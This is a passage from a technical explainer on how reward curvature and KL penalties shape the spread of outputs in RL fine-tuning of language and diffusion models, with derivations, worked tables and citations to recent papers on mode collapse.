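The 91% figure assumes that the reward depends equally on every coordinate. A more general quadratic reward is $-(x-c)^\top Q (x-c)$, where the matrix $Q$ sets how sharply the reward falls in each direction and no direction has a negative weight. The same algebra gives a shortfall of

$$\mathrm{tr}(Q\Sigma) + (\mu-c)^\top Q (\mu-c).$$

If $Q$ is diagonal, this multiplies each coordinate's variance and squared offset by that coordinate's weight. A coordinate with weight zero adds nothing to the shortfall, however widely it varies. Suppose the reward depends on only 10 of the 1,000 coordinates and the whole offset, of length 10, lies within those 10. The shortfall is then 10 + 100 = 110, and the share due to spread drops from 91% to 9%. The total number of coordinates is therefore a poor guide to the shortfall from spread, which depends on how many of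 them affect the reward.

Experiments with noise in a model's weights, rather than in its outputs, show how many directions a reward can ignore. *Evolution strategies* are training methods that add random noise to the weights, score several noisy copies of the model and move the weights towards the noise that scored well. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, analyse the method with a quadratic reward $-\tfrac12\theta^\top Q\theta$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights. They show that normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ around the weights $\theta_0$ gives an expected reward of

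$$-\tfrac12\theta_0^\top Q\theta_0 - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(Q),$$

which is again an offset term plus a spread term. Along directions where $Q$ is zero, the reward gives no guidance, and the weights wander at random from one update to the next.

They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with about four billion weights, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Evolution strategies reached 75.1% accuracy and GRPO 74.5%, but evolution strategies moved the weights a distance of 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. If no direction of movement affected the reward, their random-walk formula would give a distance of 86.8 after the 100 updates, so almost all of the movement looks like random drift that didn't lower the reward. It did hurt performance elsewhere. After training on four tasks in turn, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge not used in training, had fallen from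 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but risen to 78.3% with GRPO.

For text, the coordinates could be features such as length, politeness or expressed confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature spurious if the expected true reward, given the prompt and the other features, doesn't depend on it. Spread along such a feature doesn't lower the expected reward, but training can still reduce it if the feature is correlated with one that affects the reward. Suppose two normally distributed coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the reward depends only on the first. If training fixes the first coordinate at its target and leaves the relation between the two unchanged, the variance of the second falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, even though narrowing it does nothing to raise the reward.

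Lamparth and colleagues found a similar link between the averages of features. When they added a length penalty to the reward for a Llama model with three billion parameters, its answers became shorter as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly.

### Rewards that curve upward

Flipping the sign of the quadratic penalty $-(x-c)^2$ gives the reward $r(x) = (x-c)^2$. Its expected value is the variance plus the squared offset of the mean from $c$, so each extra unit of variance raises the expected reward by one unit. For a linear reward, the expected value depends only on the mean. So whether spread raises or lowers the expected reward at a fixed mean depends on whether the reward curves upward or downward.

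If outputs can be any number, a reward that grows with squared distance has no best sampler, because more variance always increases the expected reward. A KL penalty may not be enough to prevent this. With a reward of $\gamma x^2$ and a standard normal reference model, an optimum exists only if the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is larger than $2\gamma$. Lamparth and colleagues impose this condition on their quadratic examples.

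A sampler can maximize the expected reward without any variance, even when the reward favors variance. Suppose outputs must lie between −1 and 1 and the reward is $x^2$. An even mix of −1 and 1 has variance 1 and mean 0, so its expected reward is 1. A sampler that always outputs 1 has variance 0 and squared mean 1, so its expected reward is also 1. With the mean fixed, more variance raises the expected reward. If the mean can change, some sampler with a single output does at least as well as any mixture, as under any other reward.

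### An approximation for other smooth rewards

Most rewards are not quadratic, but a smooth one looks quadratic over a small enough region. Near the mean, a Taylor expansion gives

$$r(x) \approx r(\mu) + \nabla r(\mu)^\top (x-\mu) + \tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top H (x-\mu),$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward at $\mu$. Averaging removes the linear term and leaves

$$E[r(x)] \approx r(\mu) + \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H).$$

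In one dimension, the correction is half the reward's second derivative times the variance. For the quadratic reward, the second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the formula is exact and reproduces the identity.

At a peak, the reward curves downward or is flat in every direction, so to second order, spread can't raise the expected reward there. How much spread lowers it depends on how sharp the peak is. Suppose one peak has a reward of 1.0 and second derivative −10, and a broader one has a reward of 0.9 and second derivative −1. A sampler with variance $v$ has an expected reward of about $1 - 5v$ on the sharp peak and $0.9 - 0.5v$ on the broad one. If $v$ has to be above about 0.022, the broad peak gives the higher expected reward. At $v = 0.05$, the expected reward is about 0.875 on the broad peak and 0.75 on the sharp one.

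Some training methods use this effect deliberately. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents with evolution strategies. For normally distributed noise in the weights, they derive the same correction, $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace of the Hessian, with an error of order $\sigma^4$. They interpret it as a penalty on sharp optima. Their method starts with larger noise and gradually reduces it, keeping some at the end if the model must generalise to new tasks. If only the current task matters, the noise goes to zero, which removes the bias towards flat regions.

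The approximation is accurate only when the spread is small compared with the distance over which the curvature changes. It also ignores skewness, which adds a term equal to one sixth of the third derivative times the third central moment. This term is zero for normal noise.

The approximation fails when the reward jumps. Suppose an output earns 1 if it is above 0 and nothing otherwise. The second derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the formula predicts that spread has no effect. But a normal sampler with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 earns 0.84 on average, whereas always outputting 1 would earn 1. With the mean at −1, the same spread raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.16. Rewards for right and wrong answers jump in this way, but the *expected* reward of a language model can still be a smooth function of its weights, because small changes in the weights make small changes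 in the probabilities of its answers. Zheng and colleagues can therefore apply their formula to tasks that an agent either completes or fails.

### When more variance earns more reward

The quadratic reward has another unusual property: it keeps falling, ever more steeply, as an output moves away from the target. Many rewards level off, because an answer that is already useless can't get much worse. A simple example is the bell-shaped reward

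$$r(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

which is 1 at the target and close to 0 a few widths $w$ away. Suppose the sampler is normal with variance $v$ and its mean is a distance $d$ from the target. As a function of $x$, this reward is $w\sqrt{2\pi}$ times a normal density with variance $w^2$. The integral of the product of two normal densities is itself a normal density, evaluated at the distance between their means, with the two variances added. The expected reward is therefore

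$$E[r(x)] = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+v}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(w^2+v)}\right).$$

More variance makes the fraction in front smaller, because the sampler puts less probability on any one small region. It also brings the exponential closer to 1, because the target is now fewer standard deviations away. To find the best balance, write $u = w^2 + v$ and differentiate the logarithm:

$$\frac{d}{du}\left(\ln w - \tfrac12\ln u - \frac{d^2}{2u}\right) = \frac{d^2-u}{2u^2}.$$

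The expected reward rises with $u$ until $u = d^2$ and falls after that. Since $u$ can't be less than $w^2$, the best variance is $d^2 - w^2$ when $d$ exceeds $w$, and zero otherwise. With $w = 1$:

| Distance $d$ | Reward, $v = 0$ | Reward, $v = 1$ | Reward, $v = 8$ | Best variance | Reward at the best variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.333 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.551 | 0.315 | 0 | 0.607 |
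| 2 | 0.135 | 0.260 | 0.267 | 3 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.075 | 0.202 | 8 | 0.202 |

When the mean is at a distance of 3 from the target, a sampler with variance 8 has an expected reward of 0.202, about 18 times the 0.011 it would have with no spread. As training moves the mean from a distance of 3 to 2 to 1, the best variance falls from 8 to 3 to 0, so at a distance of 1 any spread lowers the expected reward. A drop in variance late in training may therefore simply be a sign that the mean has moved close to the target.

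The second-order approximation correctly places the turning point at one width from the bell's centre, because the bell curves upward beyond that distance and downward within it. But it doesn't show how much variance to use. For $d = 3$, it predicts 0.016 at variance 0.1, which is correct to three decimals, but 0.367 at variance 8, where the true value is 0.202. The prediction keeps rising without limit as the variance grows, even though the reward can never exceed 1.

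In many dimensions, spread raises the expected reward only when the mean is much farther from the target. Suppose a normal sampler has the same variance $v$ in each of $k$ independent directions, and the reward is a bell-shaped function of distance from the target, with width $w$. The same calculation gives a best variance of $d^2/k - w^2$, so spread helps only when the mean's offset $d$ is greater than $w\sqrt k$. With 1,000 directions and $w = 1$, the threshold is 31.6. The threshold grows with $k$ because most random directions lead away from the target, so widely spread samples rarely land near it.

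These results apply to normal samplers with a fixed mean. A sampler that can move its mean to the target and remove its variance earns the full reward of 1. If the sampler doesn't have to be normal, the mean and variance no longer determine the reward. For example, suppose the target is 0, $w = 1$, and a sampler outputs 0 in 99% of draws and 300 in the remaining 1%. Its mean is 3 and its variance is 891, yet it earns 0.99, nearly five times as much as the best normal sampler with the same mean. The outliers earn almost nothing under the bell-shaped reward, but they make up only 1% of draws. Under the quadratic reward $-x^2$, the same sampler would earn −900, by far the worst score in this comparison, because the penalty for each outlier is the square of its distance from the target.

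### What variance does not count

Under a quadratic reward, two samplers with the same mean and variance have the same expected reward, regardless of how many modes they have. With a target of 0, a standard normal sampler and an even mix of −1 and 1 both have an expected reward of −1, although the mix never outputs the target. A sampler that outputs 0 in 99% of draws and −10 and 10 in 0.5% each also has an expected reward of −1.

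A quadratic reward also has only one best output, so it can't represent a task with two equally good kinds of answer. Such a task needs a reward with two peaks, such as minus the squared distance to −1 or 1, whichever is nearer. The earlier sampler with total variance 1 has two narrow peaks of standard deviation 0.1, centred at ±0.995. Under the two-peaked reward, the identity applies within each of the sampler's peaks, where the variance is 0.01 and the squared offset is 0.000025, so the shortfall is about 0.010. The distance between the peaks doesn't reduce the expected reward, which would stay exactly the same if the sampler lost one peak entirely.

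## How much spread a KL penalty preserves

Maximising expected reward does not require a sampler to keep any output but the best. A KL penalty is the usual way to preserve spread. A known formula gives the sampler that maximises expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence, and we can use it to calculate how much spread remains at a given beta.

### The tilted distribution

For a reference model $p_{ref}$ and a penalty strength $\beta$, define

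$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{ref}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_{ref}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the *tilted distribution*. It multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see that it is the optimum, put the whole objective under one sum:

$$E_p[r] - \beta D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{ref}) = -\beta\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_{ref}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}} = \beta\ln Z - \beta D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\beta).$$

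The term $\beta \ln Z$ does not depend on $p$, and the remaining divergence is zero when $p = p_\beta$ and positive otherwise. So the tilted distribution is the only optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets the same answer with a Lagrange multiplier.

In the earlier example, answers A and B had rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gave each answer half the time. At beta = 1, the optimal model gives A 73% of the time and scores 0.620, compared with 0.532 for the 90/10 split. At beta = 0.1, the optimal model gives A 99.995% of the time.

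*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that the tilted distribution also has the smallest KL divergence from the reference among all samplers whose expected reward reaches a given floor. The paper concludes that a sampler can satisfy the usual objective while concentrating on a narrow subset of high-reward outputs. This is right when the floor is close to the highest possible reward. With a modest floor, the closest sampler to a broad reference is itself broad, because narrowing it further would add divergence that isn't needed to reach the floor.

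The strength of a KL penalty depends on the scale of the reward as well as on beta. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by $c$ at a fixed beta has the same effect as dividing beta by $c$. GRPO changes the scale during training because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If a quarter of the answers to a question are correct, the standard deviation is 0.43, and DeepSeekMath's beta of 0.04 acts like a beta of 0.017 on the raw reward. If 99% are correct, it acts like a beta of 0.004. The penalty therefore weakens relative to the raw reward as accuracy approaches 100%.

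Changing the reference model also weakens the KL penalty. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses training in rounds, with beta fixed and each round's optimum used as the next round's reference. The exponents add across rounds, so ten rounds at beta = 0.1 produce the same sampler as one round at beta = 0.01.

### A normal reference and a quadratic reward

Suppose the reference model is a standard normal distribution and the reward is $-(x-1)^2$. The logarithm of the tilted density is, up to a constant,

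$$-\frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-1)^2}{\beta} = -\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{2}{\beta}\right)x^2 + \frac{2}{\beta}x + \text{constant}.$$

This is a normal density whose variance is the reciprocal of $1 + 2/\beta$ and whose mean is $2/\beta$ times that variance:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{2}{2+\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\beta}{2+\beta}.$$

The mean offset is $1 - 2/(2+\beta) = \beta/(2+\beta)$, which equals the variance. The expected reward is the negative sum of the variance and the squared offset.

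| Beta | Mean | Variance | Expected reward | KL divergence from reference | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.909 | 0.091 | −0.099 | 1.16 | 0.020 |
| 0.02 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | −0.010 | 2.30 | 0.0002 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |

For small $\beta$, the variance is about $\beta/2$ and the squared offset is only about $\beta^2/4$. Variance accounts for two thirds of the shortfall in reward at $\beta = 2$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.02$, so at the smaller value almost all the reward lost under the penalty is due to the spread it preserves.

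Little spread survives because the KL divergence grows slowly as the sampler narrows, as the KL column shows. The divergence of a normal sampler with mean $m$ and variance $v$ from the standard normal is $\frac12(v + m^2 - 1 - \ln v)$. Once the sampler is narrow, dividing its standard deviation by ten adds only about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which at beta = 0.02 is a penalty equal to 0.046 of reward. The divergence becomes infinite as the variance approaches zero, so the optimum keeps some spread at any positive beta.

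At the optimum, the KL penalty preserves all the spread in directions that the reward ignores, provided they are independent of the directions it scores. If the reference has independent standard normal coordinates and the reward weights the squared error in one of them by $q$, that coordinate ends with variance $\beta/(\beta+2q)$, which equals 1 when $q$ is zero. If the coordinates are correlated, the penalty preserves how the ignored coordinate depends on the scored one, so in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the ignored coordinate falls to 0.19 as $\beta$ goes to zero.

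With a reward that curves upward, the same calculation gives a wider sampler. For $r(x) = gx^2$ with $g > 0$, the tilted density is proportional to $e^{-(1-2g/\beta)x^2/2}$, so the mean stays at 0 and the variance becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-2g/\beta}.$$

When $2g/\beta$ is 0.5, the variance is 2; at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Once the ratio reaches 1, the density no longer falls off at large $x$ and no constant $Z$ can normalise it. Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, states the general condition for outputs that vary continuously: $e^{r/\beta}$ must have a finite average under the reference model. Here the failure is easy to see directly. A normal sampler with mean 0 and variance $v$ has the objective

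$$gv - \frac{\beta}{2}(v - 1 - \ln v) = \left(g-\frac{\beta}{2}\right)v + \frac{\beta}{2}(1+\ln v).$$

If $g$ is at least $\beta/2$, the KL-penalized objective grows without limit as $v$ increases, so no sampler is optimal. Depending on how the reward curves, the optimal sampler under a KL penalty can have less spread than the reference or more, or it may not exist.

### The rate at which a weaker penalty raises the reward

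Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty. Differentiating the logarithm of $Z$ gives the expected reward of the tilted distribution:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\ln Z = \frac{\sum_x r(x)\,p_{ref}(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{\sum_x p_{ref}(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}} = E_{p_\beta}[r].$$

Differentiating once more with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E_{p_\beta}[r] = E_{p_\beta}[r^2] - \left(E_{p_\beta}[r]\right)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{p_\beta}(r).$$

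Expected reward rises with $1/\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of reward among the tuned sampler's outputs. A variance can't be negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the expected reward at the optimum, and leaves it unchanged only if all the reference model's outputs have the same reward.

In the normal example, the variance of reward is 1.0 at beta = 2 and 0.020 at beta = 0.2. Lowering beta from 2 to 0.2 raises expected reward by 0.65. Lowering beta further to 0.02 adds only 0.089 and removes 89% of the remaining variance.

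The identity has the same form as the law for the speed of learning under the replicator equation because the tilted distribution satisfies $dp_\beta(x)/d\lambda = p_\beta(x)\,(r(x) - E_{p_\beta}[r])$, which is the replicator equation with $\lambda$ in place of time. Natural gradient ascent on expected reward alone, starting from the reference model, therefore passes through each tilted distribution in turn. In this idealised setting, stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty. For example, stopping at time 10 gives the same sampler as training to convergence with beta = 0.1.

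### Which outputs keep their probability

GX-Chen and colleagues base their analysis on the ratio between two outputs. The constant $Z$ cancels, leaving

$$\ln\frac{p_\beta(x_1)}{p_\beta(x_2)} = \ln\frac{p_{ref}(x_1)}{p_{ref}(x_2)} + \frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}.$$

If the two outputs have equal reference probabilities, the ratio of their tuned probabilities at a given beta depends only on the reward gap and grows exponentially with it. At beta = 0.001, which is reportedly a common value, a gap of 0.1 makes the better output $e^{100}$ times likelier, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ times, so the weaker output practically never appears. At beta = 0.04, the same gap makes the better output only about 12 times likelier, so the weaker one still appears regularly.

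The reference model's relative probabilities do little to preserve spread. An output with 1% of the probability under the reference model has 99% under the tuned model once its reward exceeds every other reward by about 9.2 times beta. At beta = 0.01, that is a gap of 0.092.

When two outputs have the same reward, the last term of the formula vanishes, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model at every beta. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two correct answers, one 15 times likelier than the other both before and after tuning. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* extends the result to groups of outputs. It splits the KL divergence into a part for probability that moves between groups and a part for changes within each group. If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, changes within the group add to the penalty without raising expected reward,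 so the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions within that group.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity as the probability that two correct answers to a question are of different kinds. For tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, this probability is exactly the same at the KL optimum as in the reference model. How much diversity this preserves therefore depends on the reference model. If it produces two kinds of correct answer at a ratio of 15 to 1, the probability is 0.12, compared with 0.5 for an even split.

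An entropy bonus changes the ratio between outputs with equal reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus of weight $\eta$ makes the optimum proportional to $p_{ref}^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,e^{r/(\beta+\eta)}$. If $\eta = \beta$, the 15 to 1 ratio shrinks to its square root, about 3.9 to 1. But the bonus also raises the share of bad outputs.

When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, beta determines which output is likelier. In one of their examples, a sampler chooses among 100 outputs, and there are two modes of high reward. A familiar mode has reward 0.75 and reference log-probability of about −4.05, and a better but rarer one has reward 1.0 and log-probability of about −5.95. The two end up equally likely when

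$$\beta = \frac{1.0 - 0.75}{5.95 - 4.05} \approx 0.132.$$

At beta = 0.15 the familiar mode is 1.3 times as likely as the better one, and at 0.10 the better mode is 1.8 times as likely as the familiar one. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained the sampler, its preference switched at a beta between these two values, as predicted. Below about 0.06 the better mode is more than ten times as likely, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Raising beta well above 0.132, where the two modes are equally likely, favours the familiar mode and also returns probability to the poor outputs.

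GX-Chen and colleagues describe the target under common settings as "unimodal". They call a target multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability, a stricter standard than having several peaks. By that standard, a sampler that keeps the reference model's 15 to 1 ratio between two correct answers has a poor target, although it has lost nothing the reference model had. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), replaces "unimodal" in its abstract with the more careful claim that the target's mass tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region. It still lists equal rewards for all correct answers as one of the causes.

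When rewards are equal, the claim holds only if the reference model already strongly prefers one correct answer, a condition that the 2025 version states in its introduction. In the experiment with the replies "1" and "2", a model that reached the KL optimum would have kept the reference model's mixture of the two numbers, but nearly every run ended with a single number. Unless the reference model already gave that number almost always, the objective can't explain the whole collapse, and drift during training must account for the rest.

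### Reversing the order of the KL divergence

A flexible model can match both peaks of a two-peaked target whether it minimises the ordinary, or reverse, KL divergence or forward KL, so the spread of its outputs depends on the target. A popular rule of thumb is that minimising reverse KL concentrates a model on one mode, while minimising forward KL makes it cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this rule to cases where the model is too simple to match its target. For example, a single normal distribution fitted to a target with two peaks will settle on one peak under reverse KL and stretch across both under forward KL.

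With a forward KL penalty, the objective is $E_p[r] - \beta D_{KL}(p_{ref}\,\|\,p)$. Setting its derivative equal to a constant $\Lambda$ for every output gives $r(x) + \beta\,p_{ref}(x)/p(x) = \Lambda$, and therefore

$$p(x) = \frac{\beta\,p_{ref}(x)}{\Lambda - r(x)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a different family of distributions. Outputs with equal rewards again keep the reference ratio, but a reward gap now acts through a fraction instead of an exponential. For answers A and B, with rewards 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities, the worse answer keeps the following share:

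| Beta | Share of B, ordinary KL penalty | Share of B, forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ | 0.0050 |

The last row also describes a reward gap of 0.1 at beta = 0.001, since only the ratio of gap to beta matters. In that row, forward KL leaves the weaker answer far more probability than the ordinary penalty does, but the better answer still has 99.5%. In general, if the best output's reward is higher than every other output's by at least $\Delta$, the formula gives the others a combined probability of at most $\beta/\Delta$, which goes to zero as beta does.

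*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves a related result for strategies, which are groups of answers that training reinforces together. With a penalty based on either the KL divergence or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, the optimum puts almost all the probability on the best strategy once its lead over the second-best is large enough relative to beta. The paper concludes that no fixed penalty can always prevent concentration. The theorem does not apply when the two best strategies tie, because the lead is then zero.

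A weakness of forward KL is that, unlike the ordinary penalty, it does not penalize outputs that the reference model never gives. Suppose every output of the reference model has a reward of 1, and an output it never gives has a reward of 1.1. At beta = 0.01, the optimum under forward KL puts 90% of the probability on the new output. Under the ordinary penalty, any probability there would make the divergence infinite. Allowing the new output is an advantage if it is a real discovery, but if it exploits an error in the reward model, forward KL has failed to prevent what the penalty is mainly meant to prevent.

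The distinction between forward and reverse KL is also less clear in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that some methods, including GRPO, may have accidentally estimated the forward KL instead of the intended reverse KL.

### Why keeping every output possible is not enough

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, claim to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They train a generator to turn correct reasoning steps into plausible wrong ones, against a reward model trained to detect the errors. The generator's objective includes a KL penalty, so its optimum against a fixed reward model is the tilted distribution. If the reference model gives every output some probability, the tilted distribution does too, because an exponential is never zero. They conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

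The proof is correct but establishes very little about spread. In the game, an error that fools the reward model earns 1 and an error that it catches earns 0. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the tilt multiplies the probability of an error that always fools the reward model, relative to one that never does, by about 22,000. At 0.01, the factor is $e^{100}$. Errors that never fool the model keep a positive probability in both cases, as the theorem requires, but at 0.01 nobody would ever see one. Juneja and colleagues remark that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward outputs as the penalty strength goes to zero.

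A language model can keep every output possible without a KL penalty. The softmax function gives each token a positive probability whenever the logits are finite, so a model trained on expected reward alone also has full support, even if it repeats a single answer in practice.

A more useful guarantee puts a number on the loss. Since $Z$ is at most $e^{r_{max}/\beta}$, where $r_{max}$ is the highest reward,

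$$p_\beta(x) \ge p_{ref}(x)\,e^{-(r_{max}-r(x))/\beta}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output's probability falls by more than a factor of about 2.7 at beta = 1. At beta = 0.1 the worst possible factor is about 22,000, and at 0.001 it has 435 digits. The penalty therefore preserves spread when beta is comparable to the differences in reward, but does little when beta is much smaller. Liu and colleagues likewise find that in image models, if a single output has the highest reward, the optimum collapses onto it as beta goes to zero. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the KL term merely opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

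### What it costs to drop a mode

Suppose the reference model gives two kinds of answer equally often, and a tuned sampler gives only one kind, with the relative probabilities of answers within that kind unchanged. Each remaining answer is exactly twice as likely as before, so the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At beta = 0.01, this reduces the objective by 0.007. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, a mathematics model that stopped using half of its methods would offset that penalty by getting seven more answers right in a thousand.

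The KL divergence grows slowly with the number of kinds lost. It is 2.3 nats when only one of ten equally likely kinds is kept, and 6.9 nats when only one of a thousand is kept. At beta = 0.01, 6.9 nats is a penalty equal to 0.069 of reward. The optimum never drops a kind completely, but a small difference in reward can bring it close. If one of two equally likely kinds has a reward 0.014 higher than the other, the optimal split at this beta is 80/20. If the difference is 0.05, the split is 148 to 1.

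A model that always produces one exact text incurs a much larger penalty. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the text's probability under the reference model. For a text of 200 tokens, each with a typical probability of 60%, the divergence is about 102 nats. At beta = 0.01, the resulting penalty is slightly larger than the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. A KL penalty can therefore preserve varied wording but do little to preserve different kinds of answer, because most of the reference model's entropy may be in the wording.

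*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a similar argument about models trained without known answers, where an output earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of sampled answers. GRPO sums its penalty over tokens, while the reward depends only on the final answer. The paper argues that training therefore tends to change the few answer tokens and leave the long reasoning before them alone, since that captures most of the reward for a small penalty. This argument compares penalties and does not trace how training proceeds. It also assumes that the answer is still undecided when the reasoning ends. If the reasoning clearly leads to 15, the reference model might give 12 a probability of only 0.0001, and always writing 12 would then incur a penalty of 9.2 nats.

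GRPO's estimate of the KL penalty makes a lost mode even harder to notice. For each sampled token, the estimate is $\rho - \ln\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. Suppose the reference model gave two answers equally often and the current model has almost stopped giving one of them. For the answer it still gives, $\rho$ is about 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19 nats, although the true divergence is close to 0.69. The missing 0.5 comes from rare draws of the other answer, where the estimate is enormous. If no such draw occurs before training ends, that part of the penalty is never applied. Liu and colleagues describe the same limitation for image models, where the KL term acts only through samples that the current model generates.

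### When the reference model is very narrow

A KL penalty preserves the reference model's spread, so it has little to preserve if that model is already narrow. For a normal reference with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ and the reward $-(x-1)^2$, the tilted distribution has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{2s^2}{\beta+2s^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\beta s^2}{\beta+2s^2}.$$

At beta = 0.02, the mean moves to 0.990 when the reference has a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean gets only halfway to the target, and with 0.01 it reaches only 0.0099. In the last case, the penalty keeps the sampler near a bad output without preserving any useful variety. The sampler has almost no spread, and its expected reward is −0.98, barely above the reference model's −1.0001.

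Moving a sampler away from a narrow reference produces a far larger KL divergence than narrowing one that starts from a broad reference. Shifting a normal sampler by 1 without changing its standard deviation $s$ produces a divergence of $1/(2s^2)$ nats. This is 0.5 nats when $s$ is 1, 50 when $s$ is 0.1, and 5,000 when $s$ is 0.01.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this problem in simulated robot control in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Their reference model was a neural network trained on an expert's demonstrations to predict a normal distribution over actions. In situations unlike the demonstrations, where it should have been least certain, its predicted variance collapsed to nearly zero. The KL penalty then pulled the robot strongly towards actions that the network had no good basis for choosing. Rudner and colleagues proved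 that the training gradient grows without limit as the reference variance goes to zero, and linked this experimentally to slow and unstable learning.

Setting a minimum variance keeps the numbers from becoming extremely large, but they argue that the penalty still pulls towards poor actions wherever the reference is wrong. Replacing the normal distribution with the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Using a Gaussian process as the reference worked, because this statistical model's predicted variance grows with distance from the data, which made the penalty strong near the demonstrations and weak elsewhere. Robots trained this way did significantly better on walking and hand-manipulation tasks than those trained with leading alternative methods.

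## Training with sampling noise and generating without it

A KL penalty acts on the sampler used during tuning, but developers of image models often generate with a different one. During tuning, they add fresh noise at every denoising step because a deterministic step has no probability for a policy-gradient method to adjust. When they generate images for users, they usually leave out the fresh noise, which is faster and more stable. This may change the distribution of images even though the network is the same. Sheng and colleagues studied how much this switch changes expected reward, first in Gaussian models with a quadratic reward and then in two image generators.

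### What eta does

A diffusion model removes noise by following the *score*, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, which points towards more likely images. In the notation of Sheng and colleagues, the sampler follows

$$dY = \left(-f + \frac{1+\eta^2}{2}\,g^2 s\right)dt + \eta\, g\, dB,$$

where $f$ and $g$ describe how the developers added noise to the original training data, $s$ is the network's estimate of the score, and $dB$ is fresh noise. Eta = 0 removes the fresh noise, and eta = 1 gives the standard noisy sampler.

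Raising $\eta$ adds fresh noise, which widens the distribution, and strengthens the pull along the score, which narrows it. If $s$ is the true score, these effects cancel exactly. For example, the score of a standard normal distribution is $-y$, and the extra pull and fresh noise together change the variance at rate $\eta^2 g^2(1 - \text{variance})$, which is zero when the variance is 1. The noisy and deterministic samplers therefore have the same distribution before tuning if the network is exact and both start from the right noise.

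Tuning changes $s$ to raise the reward. The tuned $s$ is generally no longer the score of the distribution that the sampler passes through, so the two effects stop cancelling and the output depends on eta.

Sheng and colleagues also wanted to train with eta above 1. The usual DDIM formula can't do this in general without changing the distribution, so they used gDDIM, a generalised version that preserves the distribution at any eta if the score is exact.

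### Both samplers in closed form

In the "variance-exploding" model, the data follow a standard normal distribution and the noising process adds noise of variance $T^2$. The noisy data therefore have variance $1+T^2$, but generation starts from a normal distribution with variance $T^2$, which omits the data's own variance. The reward is $-(x-1)^2$. Tuning adjusts one number, $\theta$, which shifts the point that paths move towards from 0 to $-\theta$. The chosen $\theta$ maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty for the noisy sampler, and the deterministic sampler then uses the same $\theta$.

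With $S = 1+T^2$, their formulas give:

| Sampler | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | $\dfrac{2}{2+\beta}$ | $1 - S^{-(1+\eta^2)}$ |
| Deterministic | $\dfrac{2}{2+\beta}\cdot\dfrac{1-S^{-1/2}}{1-S^{-(1+\eta^2)/2}}$ | $1 - S^{-1}$ |

(The proof measures the KL divergence from the standard normal data distribution. The reference sampler's own output is very slightly narrower, which would change the means a little.)

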